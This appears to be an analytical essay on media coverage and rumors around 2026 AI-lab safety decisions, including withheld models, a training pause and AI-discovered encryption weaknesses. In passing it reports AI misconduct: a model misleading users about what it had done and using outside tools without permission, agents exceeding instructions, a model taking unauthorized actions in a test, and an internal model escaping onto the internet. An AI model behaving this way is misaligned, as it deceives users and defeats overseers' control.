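On March 26, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of an unannounced model in a data store that anyone could search. The company confirmed that it was testing the model with some customers and called it "a step change" in AI performance. According to Quartz, a Fortune reporter found the data, and two security researchers examined it at the magazine's request. One of them counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up an outside publishing tool.

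One of the files was a draft blog post about the model. It warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Apparent copies of the draft were online by the next day. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) describes two versions of it that differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other.

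Anthropic announced the restriction twelve days after the leak. Gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026), an AI-written summary dated April 7, reports that Amodei offered the model to people who defend computer systems while the company finished its safety measures. The best evidence for Anthropic's claim would have been working attacks on software that people still used, which the company could hardly publish, so the public received the claim without that evidence. About 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, received the model.

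That may be why there is little recorded speculation about a hidden motive. The stated reason explained the decision, and dozens of companies could check whether Anthropic had exaggerated. But sharing the model so widely also made it hard to contain. By April 23, Fortune (2026) had reported that an unauthorized group had been using it since its release, and that Anthropic was investigating whether the group had got in through an outside vendor. David Lindner, a security executive, told the magazine that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

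Later events gave doubters more reason for suspicion. The Next Web published a timeline of what it called a paradox, in which Anthropic withheld its most powerful model and then released it anyway, before the White House shut it down in June. The released version had extra safeguards, so Anthropic's two decisions were consistent, but someone who remembered only "too dangerous to release" could easily conclude that the warning had been a sales pitch.

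### "Didn't quite meet the bar"

OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra also reached the public through the press, but with an official explanation. Zeff (2026) broke the story in The Wall Street Journal on September 28, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The article included an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

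OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and other outlets had reported it by evening. The Associated Press covered it in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), and TheWrap did so in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). Both accounts differed from the Journal's.

| Account | What happened to the model | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeff | OpenAI scrapped it and would work on future models | More deception than its predecessor, and acting without permission |
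| Beaumont | OpenAI delayed it | "Security concerns", and unauthorized behavior |
| Ray | OpenAI would not release it | "High levels of deception", and going beyond what users asked |

The differences are small, but Allport and Postman found the same kind in their experiments. In Ray's version, a comparison with an earlier model became a high level of deception, though Ray may have been relying on a separate statement. Beaumont left out the deception. His phrase "security concerns" could also mislead readers, because OpenAI was already known to be worried about hacking. Fortune (2026) had reported on September 1 that OpenAI rated the earlier Astra model as "critical" for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws, and still planned to release it with limits. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, which by Jain's account had nothing to do with how well it could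 hack.

Jain called the company's standard "extremely high", but in her reported remarks she didn't quantify it or say which test the model failed. OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier Astra described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra may have passed that evaluation and then failed a stricter test for release, or OpenAI's researchers may have found the faults some other way.

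No rival explanation seems to have caught on, although the timing could have raised suspicion. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and industry executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But a named official had given specific, unflattering reasons on the day the story broke. A company seeking good publicity would probably not announce that its new product misleads its users.

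### Does the first version stick?

A leak can shape what people believe before the official account arrives. The Q* report did this in 2023, and years of denials have not entirely undone its effect. The effect of the leaks is harder to judge in the two 2026 cases because the leaked and official accounts agreed. People who heard in March that Anthropic thought Mythos was dangerous heard the same from the company in April, so nobody can say which account persuaded them.

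The leak probably made the warning more believable, for much the same reason that documents marked secret seemed better to people in Travers's experiments. Readers saw the warning before Anthropic intended, so it feels candid. But the leaked text was a draft for the company's blog and shows what Anthropic planned to tell the public. It is much weaker evidence of what staff privately believed than Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors was of his views.

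The Astra case suggests that publishing first doesn't ensure that later reports will agree. The Journal had the first and most detailed account, which described a cancellation, but the Associated Press still described a delay. How long the first report goes without an official response probably matters more to whether rumors spread. In the Q* affair, the directors said nothing publicly about the report when it appeared, whereas Anthropic confirmed the Mythos model at once and OpenAI's explanation appeared in the first article. Three cases that differ in so many other ways can't establish this, but it fits Shibutani's view that rumors grow when people lack news they trust.

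### Denying an incident in advance

Anthropic announced its third decision before the press reported it. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

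Amodei also said early on that neither an incident nor "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred" had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted his paragraph about it on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In that paragraph, Amodei doesn't say when the company made the decision or what security and alignment requirements the model would have to meet for training to begin.

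He had good reason to expect the question. On September 2, Nolan (2026) had reported that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. The public learned of that pause only afterward. OpenAI had paused training in August amid similar concerns, and again in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasted Amodei's "proactive" delay with OpenAI's September pause, which followed an internal model's escape onto the internet.

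Suppose someone who knew all this thought there was a 75 percent chance that an incident had caused any new pause. She thinks a company with no incident would always say so, and that a company hiding one would falsely deny it one time in five. If Amodei had said nothing about incidents, she would have been certain there was one. After his denial, her estimate falls to about 38 percent. If she thinks a company hiding an incident would always deny it, her estimate stays at 75 percent. A false denial would be riskier than usual here, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier and investors could sue.

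A denial can also suggest an incident to people who had not thought of one. The early reaction shows little sign of that. None of the first five comments on the LessWrong post questioned the denial. One commenter wondered whether the delay was real, and another feared a "fake out" because six weeks would take Anthropic to about the time the new Congress was seated. Five comments on one forum are a tiny sample, and the forum's readers follow AI far more closely than most people do.

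The denial covered only incidents, so it did not refute a rumor, circulating that weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported the rumor directly after the denial and cautioned that some experts thought the claims were overblown. The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley guessed that the models' cryptography results were now good enough for the NSA to have an opinion about them, and that this strengthened the case for guarding the weights.

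Anthropic will also find it harder to stay silent next time. If it extends the delay in January and says nothing about incidents, people will compare that with November and conclude that there was one. The US Navy avoids this problem by never discussing which ships carry nuclear weapons.

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a piece of fiction posted months earlier, imagined how a pause might go wrong. In the story, unverified reports claim that the real reason for the pause was that existing safety techniques had failed on a new model, and the narrator asks "what did Dario see?", as people had asked about Sutskever in 2023. In the first days after the real delay, people mostly questioned whether Anthropic had given up anything at all.

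### Safety or publicity

The argument that such decisions are publicity predates the November delay. In September, after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company making the appeal was winning the race and preparing its first public sale of shares (IPO). In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly treats Anthropic's safety measures as part of a narrative that strengthens its market position. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, went further and argued that the September appeal was designed to fail.

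The delay counts somewhat against Goertzel, since Anthropic did slow something down eleven weeks later, but it doesn't refute Karpf's argument. The share sale went ahead, raising a record $81 billion. Ortutay reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so there was no sign that investors expected it to cost the company much. But a single day's price is weak evidence about motive, especially for a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks amid rumors of a breakthrough.

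Amodei argues that the delay was a large sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. RogerDearnaley added that Anthropic was also making a sacrifice by moving researchers from building models to making them safe. According to Nolan, dozens have already moved and more than 100 are on the way. The commenter who raised "safety-washing" had a good answer to Amodei's argument. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models, its computers would be busy refining them anyway, and a six-week gap might be part of the normal cycle. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible, though employees can only expose what they know about.

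Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends on publicity. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a safety practice and uses it to attract staff and customers, which pushes its rivals to copy it. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. This only works if people hear about the practice, so a sincere company would announce its safety measures just as a cynical one would. Showing that Anthropic wanted publicity therefore does little to settle whether it was sincere.

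The suspicion that developers hold models back for publicity fits the Mythos restriction better than it fits the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saying that a model is too good at hacking warns the public but also advertises the model, while saying that it hides its actions from users is only a warning. The hacking claim could still be true, and Amodei complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that warning the public about risks had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and angling for favorable regulation.

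Some critics accept that the delay was real but think it was far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions by circumstances outsiders can't see. That last possibility gives outsiders a reason to doubt any developer that calls a delay voluntary, now that the government reportedly holds models back in private. No public evidence suggests that officials asked for this delay.

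Outsiders could check more of this than they do now. Anthropic had already let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, review its internal data and interview staff, and Amodei writes that evaluators with "employee-like access" have since begun work there. Amodei compared such monitors to bank inspectors, but Karpf objects that bank inspectors matter only because the government can punish banks for what they find. That is a fair objection to relying on evaluators to slow a company down, but they don't need the power to punish to confirm that no incident came before the delay.

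## The November 2026 rumor that AI had broken internet encryption

On November 30, when Amodei denied that an incident had caused Anthropic's training delay, many people expected the company to admit something else, because they had been hearing for days that an AI company could break RSA, the encryption behind much of online banking, shopping and messaging. Late that day Anthropic published an attack on a different kind of encryption, but the attack was far too slow to use. Some experts had known about it for two weeks but could not discuss it openly, and much of the rumor grew during that time.

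### RSA and its replacements

RSA, published in 1977, lets anyone lock a message with the recipient's public key so that only the recipient's private key can unlock it. The public key contains a number made by multiplying two primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the factors of 3,233 takes longer. In RSA-2048 the number has 617 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor it in a useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could factor such numbers efficiently. Nobody has built one nearly large enough, but the US standards agency, NIST, plans to discourage the use of RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035.

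Its replacements are post-quantum, which means cryptographers expect them to withstand quantum computers too. The two main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy in two dimensions and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in several hundred.

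### From "bombshells" to a broken RSA

America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a draft fact-check from a newsletter on information warfare, traces the rumor to speculation on X in October about AI's mathematical results, and then to anonymous posts in November. The idea was not far-fetched. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In the fall, OpenAI and Anthropic released a series of major proofs.

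On November 16, Anthropic gave independent cryptographers and the US government drafts of four papers on lattices. In *Cryptopocalypse*, a harsh critique of everyone involved, Recht (2026) traces the rumors to a presentation that Anthropic employees gave that day to cryptographers and cryptocurrency people at a conference at MIT.

The best-known person linked to the rumor was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has blogged about quantum computing for 21 years. On November 25 he wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI labs were withholding one or more bombshells in cryptography. He also predicted that some new algorithms would break systems that people were using. He added that he was much less confident about what the bombshells were and did not want to spread unverified rumors. Readers who combined his claim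 with his prediction and forgot his caveat would conclude that a lab had already broken encryption in use, but he had not written that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concluded that much of the early talk looked like a misreading of Aaronson.

Nature covered the story by the next morning, under a headline asking whether AI had just cracked internet encryption. The article reported that the rumors could not be confirmed. It also explained that a "polynomial time" algorithm, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, can still be too slow to use.

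According to Recht, the vague rumor became specific on Friday, November 27, when someone posted on X that an AI company had reportedly cracked 2048-bit RSA. Aaronson tried to correct the impression that day. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) imagines a financial newsletter writer interrupting his Thanksgiving dinner to ask about RSA. He tells the caller that he has specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He has also heard many rumors of something worse, which he can neither confirm nor dismiss.

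The caller in the sketch also misunderstands a real theorem. That week, researchers had proved that VP, an algebraic counterpart of the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, differs from VNP, a counterpart of those whose solutions they can check quickly. The caller thinks they have proved that VP equals "VPN", a virtual private network. Some real posts were just as confused and claimed that someone had proved P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, including the problems that protect encrypted data. The theorem about VP and VNP was a step toward proving the opposite. The P = NP story may also owe something to AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. The refutation showed only that these puzzles take slightly less time than expected.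 The new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, did not provide a faster way to factor numbers either.

On Saturday The Guardian ran a headline about "bombshell" revelations that could cause global chaos, though the article acknowledged that no AI company had announced anything about encryption. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced the same day that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate threat. Its customers had reason to worry, because anyone who could work out a private key from a public one could spend the coins it protects. Bitcoin uses a different method from RSA, and Coinbase added that nobody had publicly broken the signatures of any major blockchain either.

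Elon Musk wrote on Sunday, November 29, that he too had heard "from a few people" that a lab might have cracked RSA-2048. On Monday morning Reuters reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was intensively reviewing the claim. The Futurism article *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) repeated this accurately, but its full headline said the agency "warns" that RSA may have been cracked. This made the agency's review of the rumor look like evidence that the rumor was true.

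By then, someone following the news could have counted two respected publications, the head of a rival AI company and a government agency as support for the rumor, though none had contributed any evidence. A claim heard from several sources seems well supported even if it started in one place. Musk's "few people" might have heard the story from one another or from readers of Aaronson's blog. Aaronson wrote that he could not trace the chain of custody of the more alarming rumors.

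### An unpublished statement with a web address

On Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The site listed 21 cryptographers from universities and industry who would advise on how to disclose advances in code-breaking. It also listed one statement, marked "Forthcoming". Kanchwala's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* cites a report that Weis's post had over 1.9 million views by midday, and that some users took it to mean that Anthropic was about to announce a major finding.

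Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) reports that Weis then described CIRG as independent of Anthropic and denied that his post was an announcement or a deliberate hint. The group had not said whether its work was connected to the rumors, and Anthropic did not respond to questions. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes a longer series of clues, including vague posts by company employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings.

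The forthcoming statement was good evidence that somebody had found something, but poor evidence that RSA was broken, because such a group would prepare a statement about a theoretical result as readily as about a catastrophe. Suppose someone gave a 60 percent chance to there being no discovery, 35 percent to a theoretical one and 5 percent to a broken RSA, and thought an unpublished statement had an 80 percent chance of appearing if there was a discovery of either kind and a 10 percent chance if there was none. After seeing the website, she should put the chance of a broken RSA at about 11 percent and that of a theoretical discovery at about 74 percent. The chance of a broken RSA has doubled, but a theoretical discovery is still seven times as likely. People who treated the link as confirmation that RSA was broken overlooked this more likely explanation.

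Weis's clarification was accurate, but CIRG's statement came out the next day and was about Anthropic's findings, which several CIRG members had received on November 16. People who ignored Weis and expected news from Anthropic were right, but most of them were wrong about what it would be.

### The paper title that outsiders guessed

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, knew the title of one of the unpublished papers. He posted a cryptographic hash of the title on X so that he could later prove he had known it, without revealing it beforehand. A hash function converts any text into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly run it in reverse. The same text always gives the same string, so once the paper came out, anyone could hash its title and compare the result with his post.

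The method works only if outsiders can't guess the text. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this with the usual precaution of adding random characters to the title before hashing it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported DeBono's result around midday on Monday and found it extremely amusing. He first called Hoskinson one of many cryptographers briefed on the work, but later changed this to "a cryptocurrency executive", the wording quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The change leaves it unclear how Hoskinson learned the title.

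The paper's title began with "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices". Specialists could see at once that the paper concerned lattices and quantum computers, so it did not contain the rumored break of RSA on ordinary computers. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* that Wired had also pointed to lattices rather than RSA before Anthropic published anything.

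But the title also misled an expert, Aaronson, who relied on it when he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he stressed that nobody was in imminent danger. When the paper came out, he added what he called its most important new information, which was that the attack slows drastically as the lattice's rank, one measure of its size, increases. The attack's effect on real encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can remove that obstacle.

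### What Anthropic published on November 30

The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, the kind on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest. These lattices have a repeating structure that makes them more efficient to use, and the algorithm exploits that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

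n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks (the rank), and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, which is what "quasi-polynomial" means. Doubling n from 256 to 512, for example, raises its base-2 logarithm from 8 to 9. This slow growth surprised experts. Cryptographers had hoped the running time would be exponential in n, in which case doubling n would square it.

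However, the standards increase security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256. Because the number of blocks, k, is in the exponent, each added block makes the attack much slower. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible.

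NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the finding. Anthropic said it was less confident in the two standards over the long term, according to the Reuters report that Tsai quotes, but Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reports that the company still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Anthropic's three other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit. CIRG thought that researchers would probably improve the attack soon, but recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), on the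 blog of the security firm Trail of Bits, similarly concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

| Claim in circulation | Verdict | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| An AI lab has an unpublished breakthrough in code-breaking | True | Anthropic had shared its lattice papers with experts on November 16 |
| AI has cracked internet encryption | Distorted | The published attack needs a huge quantum computer and is slower than known attacks on the real standards |
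| The review group is about to announce a disaster | Distorted | Its statement was about a new attack, but advised people to keep adopting the standards |
| Germany's cybersecurity agency warns that RSA may be broken | Distorted | The agency was reviewing other people's claims |
| A lab has broken RSA-2048 | Unsupported | Nobody had published a method, shown a factored key or named a source |
| Someone has proved P = NP | Unsupported | The recent proofs answered other questions |
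| The labs have found something worse and are keeping it secret | Unsupported on November 30, later partly true | Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed other weaknesses on December 5 |

Within a week, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat. They had found them "in recent months", so they probably already knew of at least some while Aaronson was declining to dismiss the rumors. By Allport and Postman's formula, the rumor should also have been unusually strong that week, because a critical flaw in the programming language Java had just caused widespread outages and people were ready to believe that encryption was next.

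### An honest answer or rumor-mongering?

Recht blames Aaronson for starting a whisper campaign and calls the rumor-mongering irresponsible. A Financial Times newsletter called Aaronson's post "very annoying". On social media, hundreds of people accused him of seeking attention or spreading rumors, and one demanded that his university fire him for suggesting that ordinary computers could threaten encryption. Aaronson replied that this critic had invested in D-Wave, a quantum computing company. Some of the abuse was antisemitic and unrelated to what he had written.

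Aaronson says in his defense that he refused to lie when commenters on his blog asked him directly. He compares his position to hearing meowing from a bag. He was almost certain that it held a cat, but he had also heard that it held venomous snakes and live Ebola, which he could neither believe nor rule out.

That describes his post of November 27 fairly, since he told readers what he had specific information about and what he had only heard. The defense fits his post of November 25 less well. His sentence about bombshells came, by Recht's description, in the middle of a post about OpenAI's theory papers, so he seems to have raised the subject himself, at least there. He also could have declined to discuss it without lying. His readers know that he tries to answer every question, so a refusal would have been a hint, but a much weaker one than "bombshells", a word that both Nature and The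 Guardian put in their headlines. Neither headline included his doubts about what the bombshells were.

He may not have known enough to post the reassuring version first. His two posts suggest that he learned more between November 25 and 27, though he may just have become freer to talk. Waiting two days would not have harmed his readers, since they could not have protected themselves against an unnamed danger.

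A major theoretical result arrived within days, as Aaronson had predicted, and the labs did have something else. Recht had dismissed the lattice result on December 1 as a "total nothing result", partly because quantum computers big enough to run the attack do not exist. That objection applies to the lattice papers but has no bearing on what else the labs had found. Aaronson's sources were right, but that does not settle whether he should have passed on what they told him. He never made the claim that frightened people most, that RSA-2048 had been broken.

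### Why the papers waited

Aaronson said he did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumors started, since it posed no imminent threat. Recht argued that the company never had any reason for an embargo, an agreement to keep information secret until a set date. In his view, Anthropic could have posted the papers on November 16 and nothing would have happened.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the question directly. Otto reports that the company first showed the drafts to independent cryptographers and the government, then published them so other researchers could check the work. This resembles coordinated disclosure, the security practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing the details, although here the experts were assessing a result and had nothing urgent to fix.

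There was a good reason for the advance review. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed in a paper to have found a fast quantum attack on lattice problems. Specialists worried for eight days, until two researchers separately found an error that he could not fix. An incorrect paper from a famous AI company would have caused far more alarm. Advance review also let CIRG publish its assessment on the same day as the papers, so reporters had an independent explanation of what the attack could not do. Without it, they could easily have written headlines about a crack in post-quantum encryption, which would have been hard to correct.

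These reasons justify a delay better than they justify silence during it. By November 27 the secret was leaking, and Anthropic could have announced that it would soon publish a theoretical result on lattices that put no current system at risk. That would have revealed the subject, which outsiders guessed three days later anyway, but not the method. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, suggested a similar approach for the more serious case of a practical attack. He told Nature that companies should disclose that the attack exists, withhold the details and allow time to switch to safer systems.

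Anthropic may have had another difficulty that outsiders could not see in November. If it had made a statement about lattices, reporters would have asked whether it had anything else, and it probably did, so it could not truthfully have said no. Denying only that it had broken RSA would have calmed most people, if the denial was true, but like any true denial it would have left fewer systems to suspect. Anthropic has not given this as its reason, but it would explain why a company that had already arranged for experts to vouch for its harmless result said nothing about it during the weekend when people most wanted to hear.

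## The December 2026 warning about unnamed encryption weaknesses

By Tuesday, December 1, the rumor that AI had broken internet encryption seemed to be over. Anthropic had published its lattice papers the day before, and the cryptographers who reviewed them had concluded that the attack was far too slow to threaten anyone. On Wednesday, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the cryptography. Sabin (2026) wrote in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the earlier rumors had "proved overblown" but that the new warning pointed to possible breakthroughs nobody had yet made public.

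### Two texts on one website

The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director signed a joint statement, which the NSA posted on its website. After consulting the companies, they assessed that the advances currently "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA (2026) posted a notice that it alone had signed. The notice described the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

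*US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Korea Herald, reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts and that the agencies did not return its repeated messages.

Both texts can be true. In the joint statement, the agencies addressed the public and industry, and ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. They did not rule out one that is years away, or one that already exists for a few valuable targets. The NSA addressed the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which carry classified and military information. Some of that information must stay secret for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. It also warned that the security built into some hardware is difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

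Suppose the army buys a radio in 2027 that checks its software updates with an old signature method fixed in a chip, and keeps the radio for 15 years. An attack on that method that becomes practical in 2037 is no immediate threat, but it would leave the radio exposed for its last five years. Replacing the radio early would cost much more than buying a different one in the first place.

Some of the NSA's urgency also came from a deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, points out that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, so the notice came 30 days before the requirement took effect. But the deadline was probably not the only reason, because VandeHei reports that the companies' progress worried the NSA and led it to publish sooner than the companies had expected.

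The agencies could have explained all this in two sentences without helping an attacker. Without an explanation, some accounts became more alarming than the notice. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) also claimed in its headline that the agency was telling everyone to drop compromised systems, although the NSA had not written that anyone had broken anything. Sabin's article warned that buying systems with stronger safeguards could create lasting vulnerabilities, but the NSA had said this about buying systems without them. Other reporters sought calmer views from experts. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported their opinion that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, and that businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly anyway.

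### Guessing from the guidance

The obvious first guess was that the agencies meant the lattice papers, and Otto presented the NSA's push as a response to them. But the NSA was urging people to adopt the standards those papers concern. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and that the agency had referred to more than one company, whereas only Anthropic had published on lattices.

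The guidance contained a better clue, a list of methods that the NSA told operators to find and remove. It included some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that the listed methods were broken or weakened. The government's current rules did not approve them for national security systems, so operators who followed those rules should have had little to remove. The list was more useful to outsiders who wanted to know what the AI companies had found.

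*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the hints and guesses that followed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, compared the methods the NSA had flagged with those it had not. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs as RSA with much shorter keys, and each system using it relies on a particular curve, such as the US government standard P-256. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

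Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that the company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", that he could not give all the details yet, and that there was time before anyone might release the techniques. In another post he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. This was safe advice for someone planning an upgrade, but because he had been briefed, readers could easily take it as a leak. RSA was probably not affected. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for this.

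Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not an emergency. His view and Schneier's can be reconciled, because cryptographers call a method broken once someone finds an attack faster than its design allows, even if nobody could carry it out. A 256-bit curve should withstand about 2^128 steps of computation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a discovery cut this to 2^110, about 260,000 times fewer. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to recover one key. The public does not know the real figure, and "broken" covers everything from this case to an attack that takes an afternoon.

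Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the warning. Otto quotes its head, Richard Horne, urging organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their plans but recommending a "measured approach" for most users.

NIST, the civilian standards agency, disclosed very little. Late on December 3 it posted a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian takes that research to be the lattice papers, so the statement does not seem to have covered the undisclosed discoveries. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption but did not say which older encryption was at risk. Soghoian found no link to the statement on the agency's home page or news pages.

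### What Anthropic and OpenAI added

Eight companies had endorsed the government's guidance on December 2. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Two of them had made the discoveries but did not say so for another three days. When Reuters asked Anthropic and OpenAI on December 2 what the agencies meant, neither replied immediately.

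On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their work. Each company's researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so no company could remove them with an ordinary software update. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than previously planned, and to finish critical systems earlier.

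The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They explained the secrecy only indirectly, writing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

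The warning did not say which encryption was weak. Bitcoin owners needed to know this because bitcoin relies on an elliptic curve to prove that a coin's owner has authorized a payment. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) gives bitcoin prices from Bitcoin Magazine.

| Time | Approximate price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Close on Tuesday, December 1, the day before the warning | $59,600 |
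| Saturday, December 5, just before the companies' statement | $43,300 |
| Three minutes after the statement | $44,700 |
| Mid-afternoon the same day | $43,200 |

The warning probably did not cause all of bitcoin's fall of more than a quarter, since technology shares were also dropping that week. The few minutes after the statement give clearer evidence of how the news affected the price. Reassurance from the two companies that knew most raised it by about 3 percent, but the gain was gone within hours. Traders may have noticed on rereading that the companies had called the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public without saying whether bitcoin's elliptic curve was safe.

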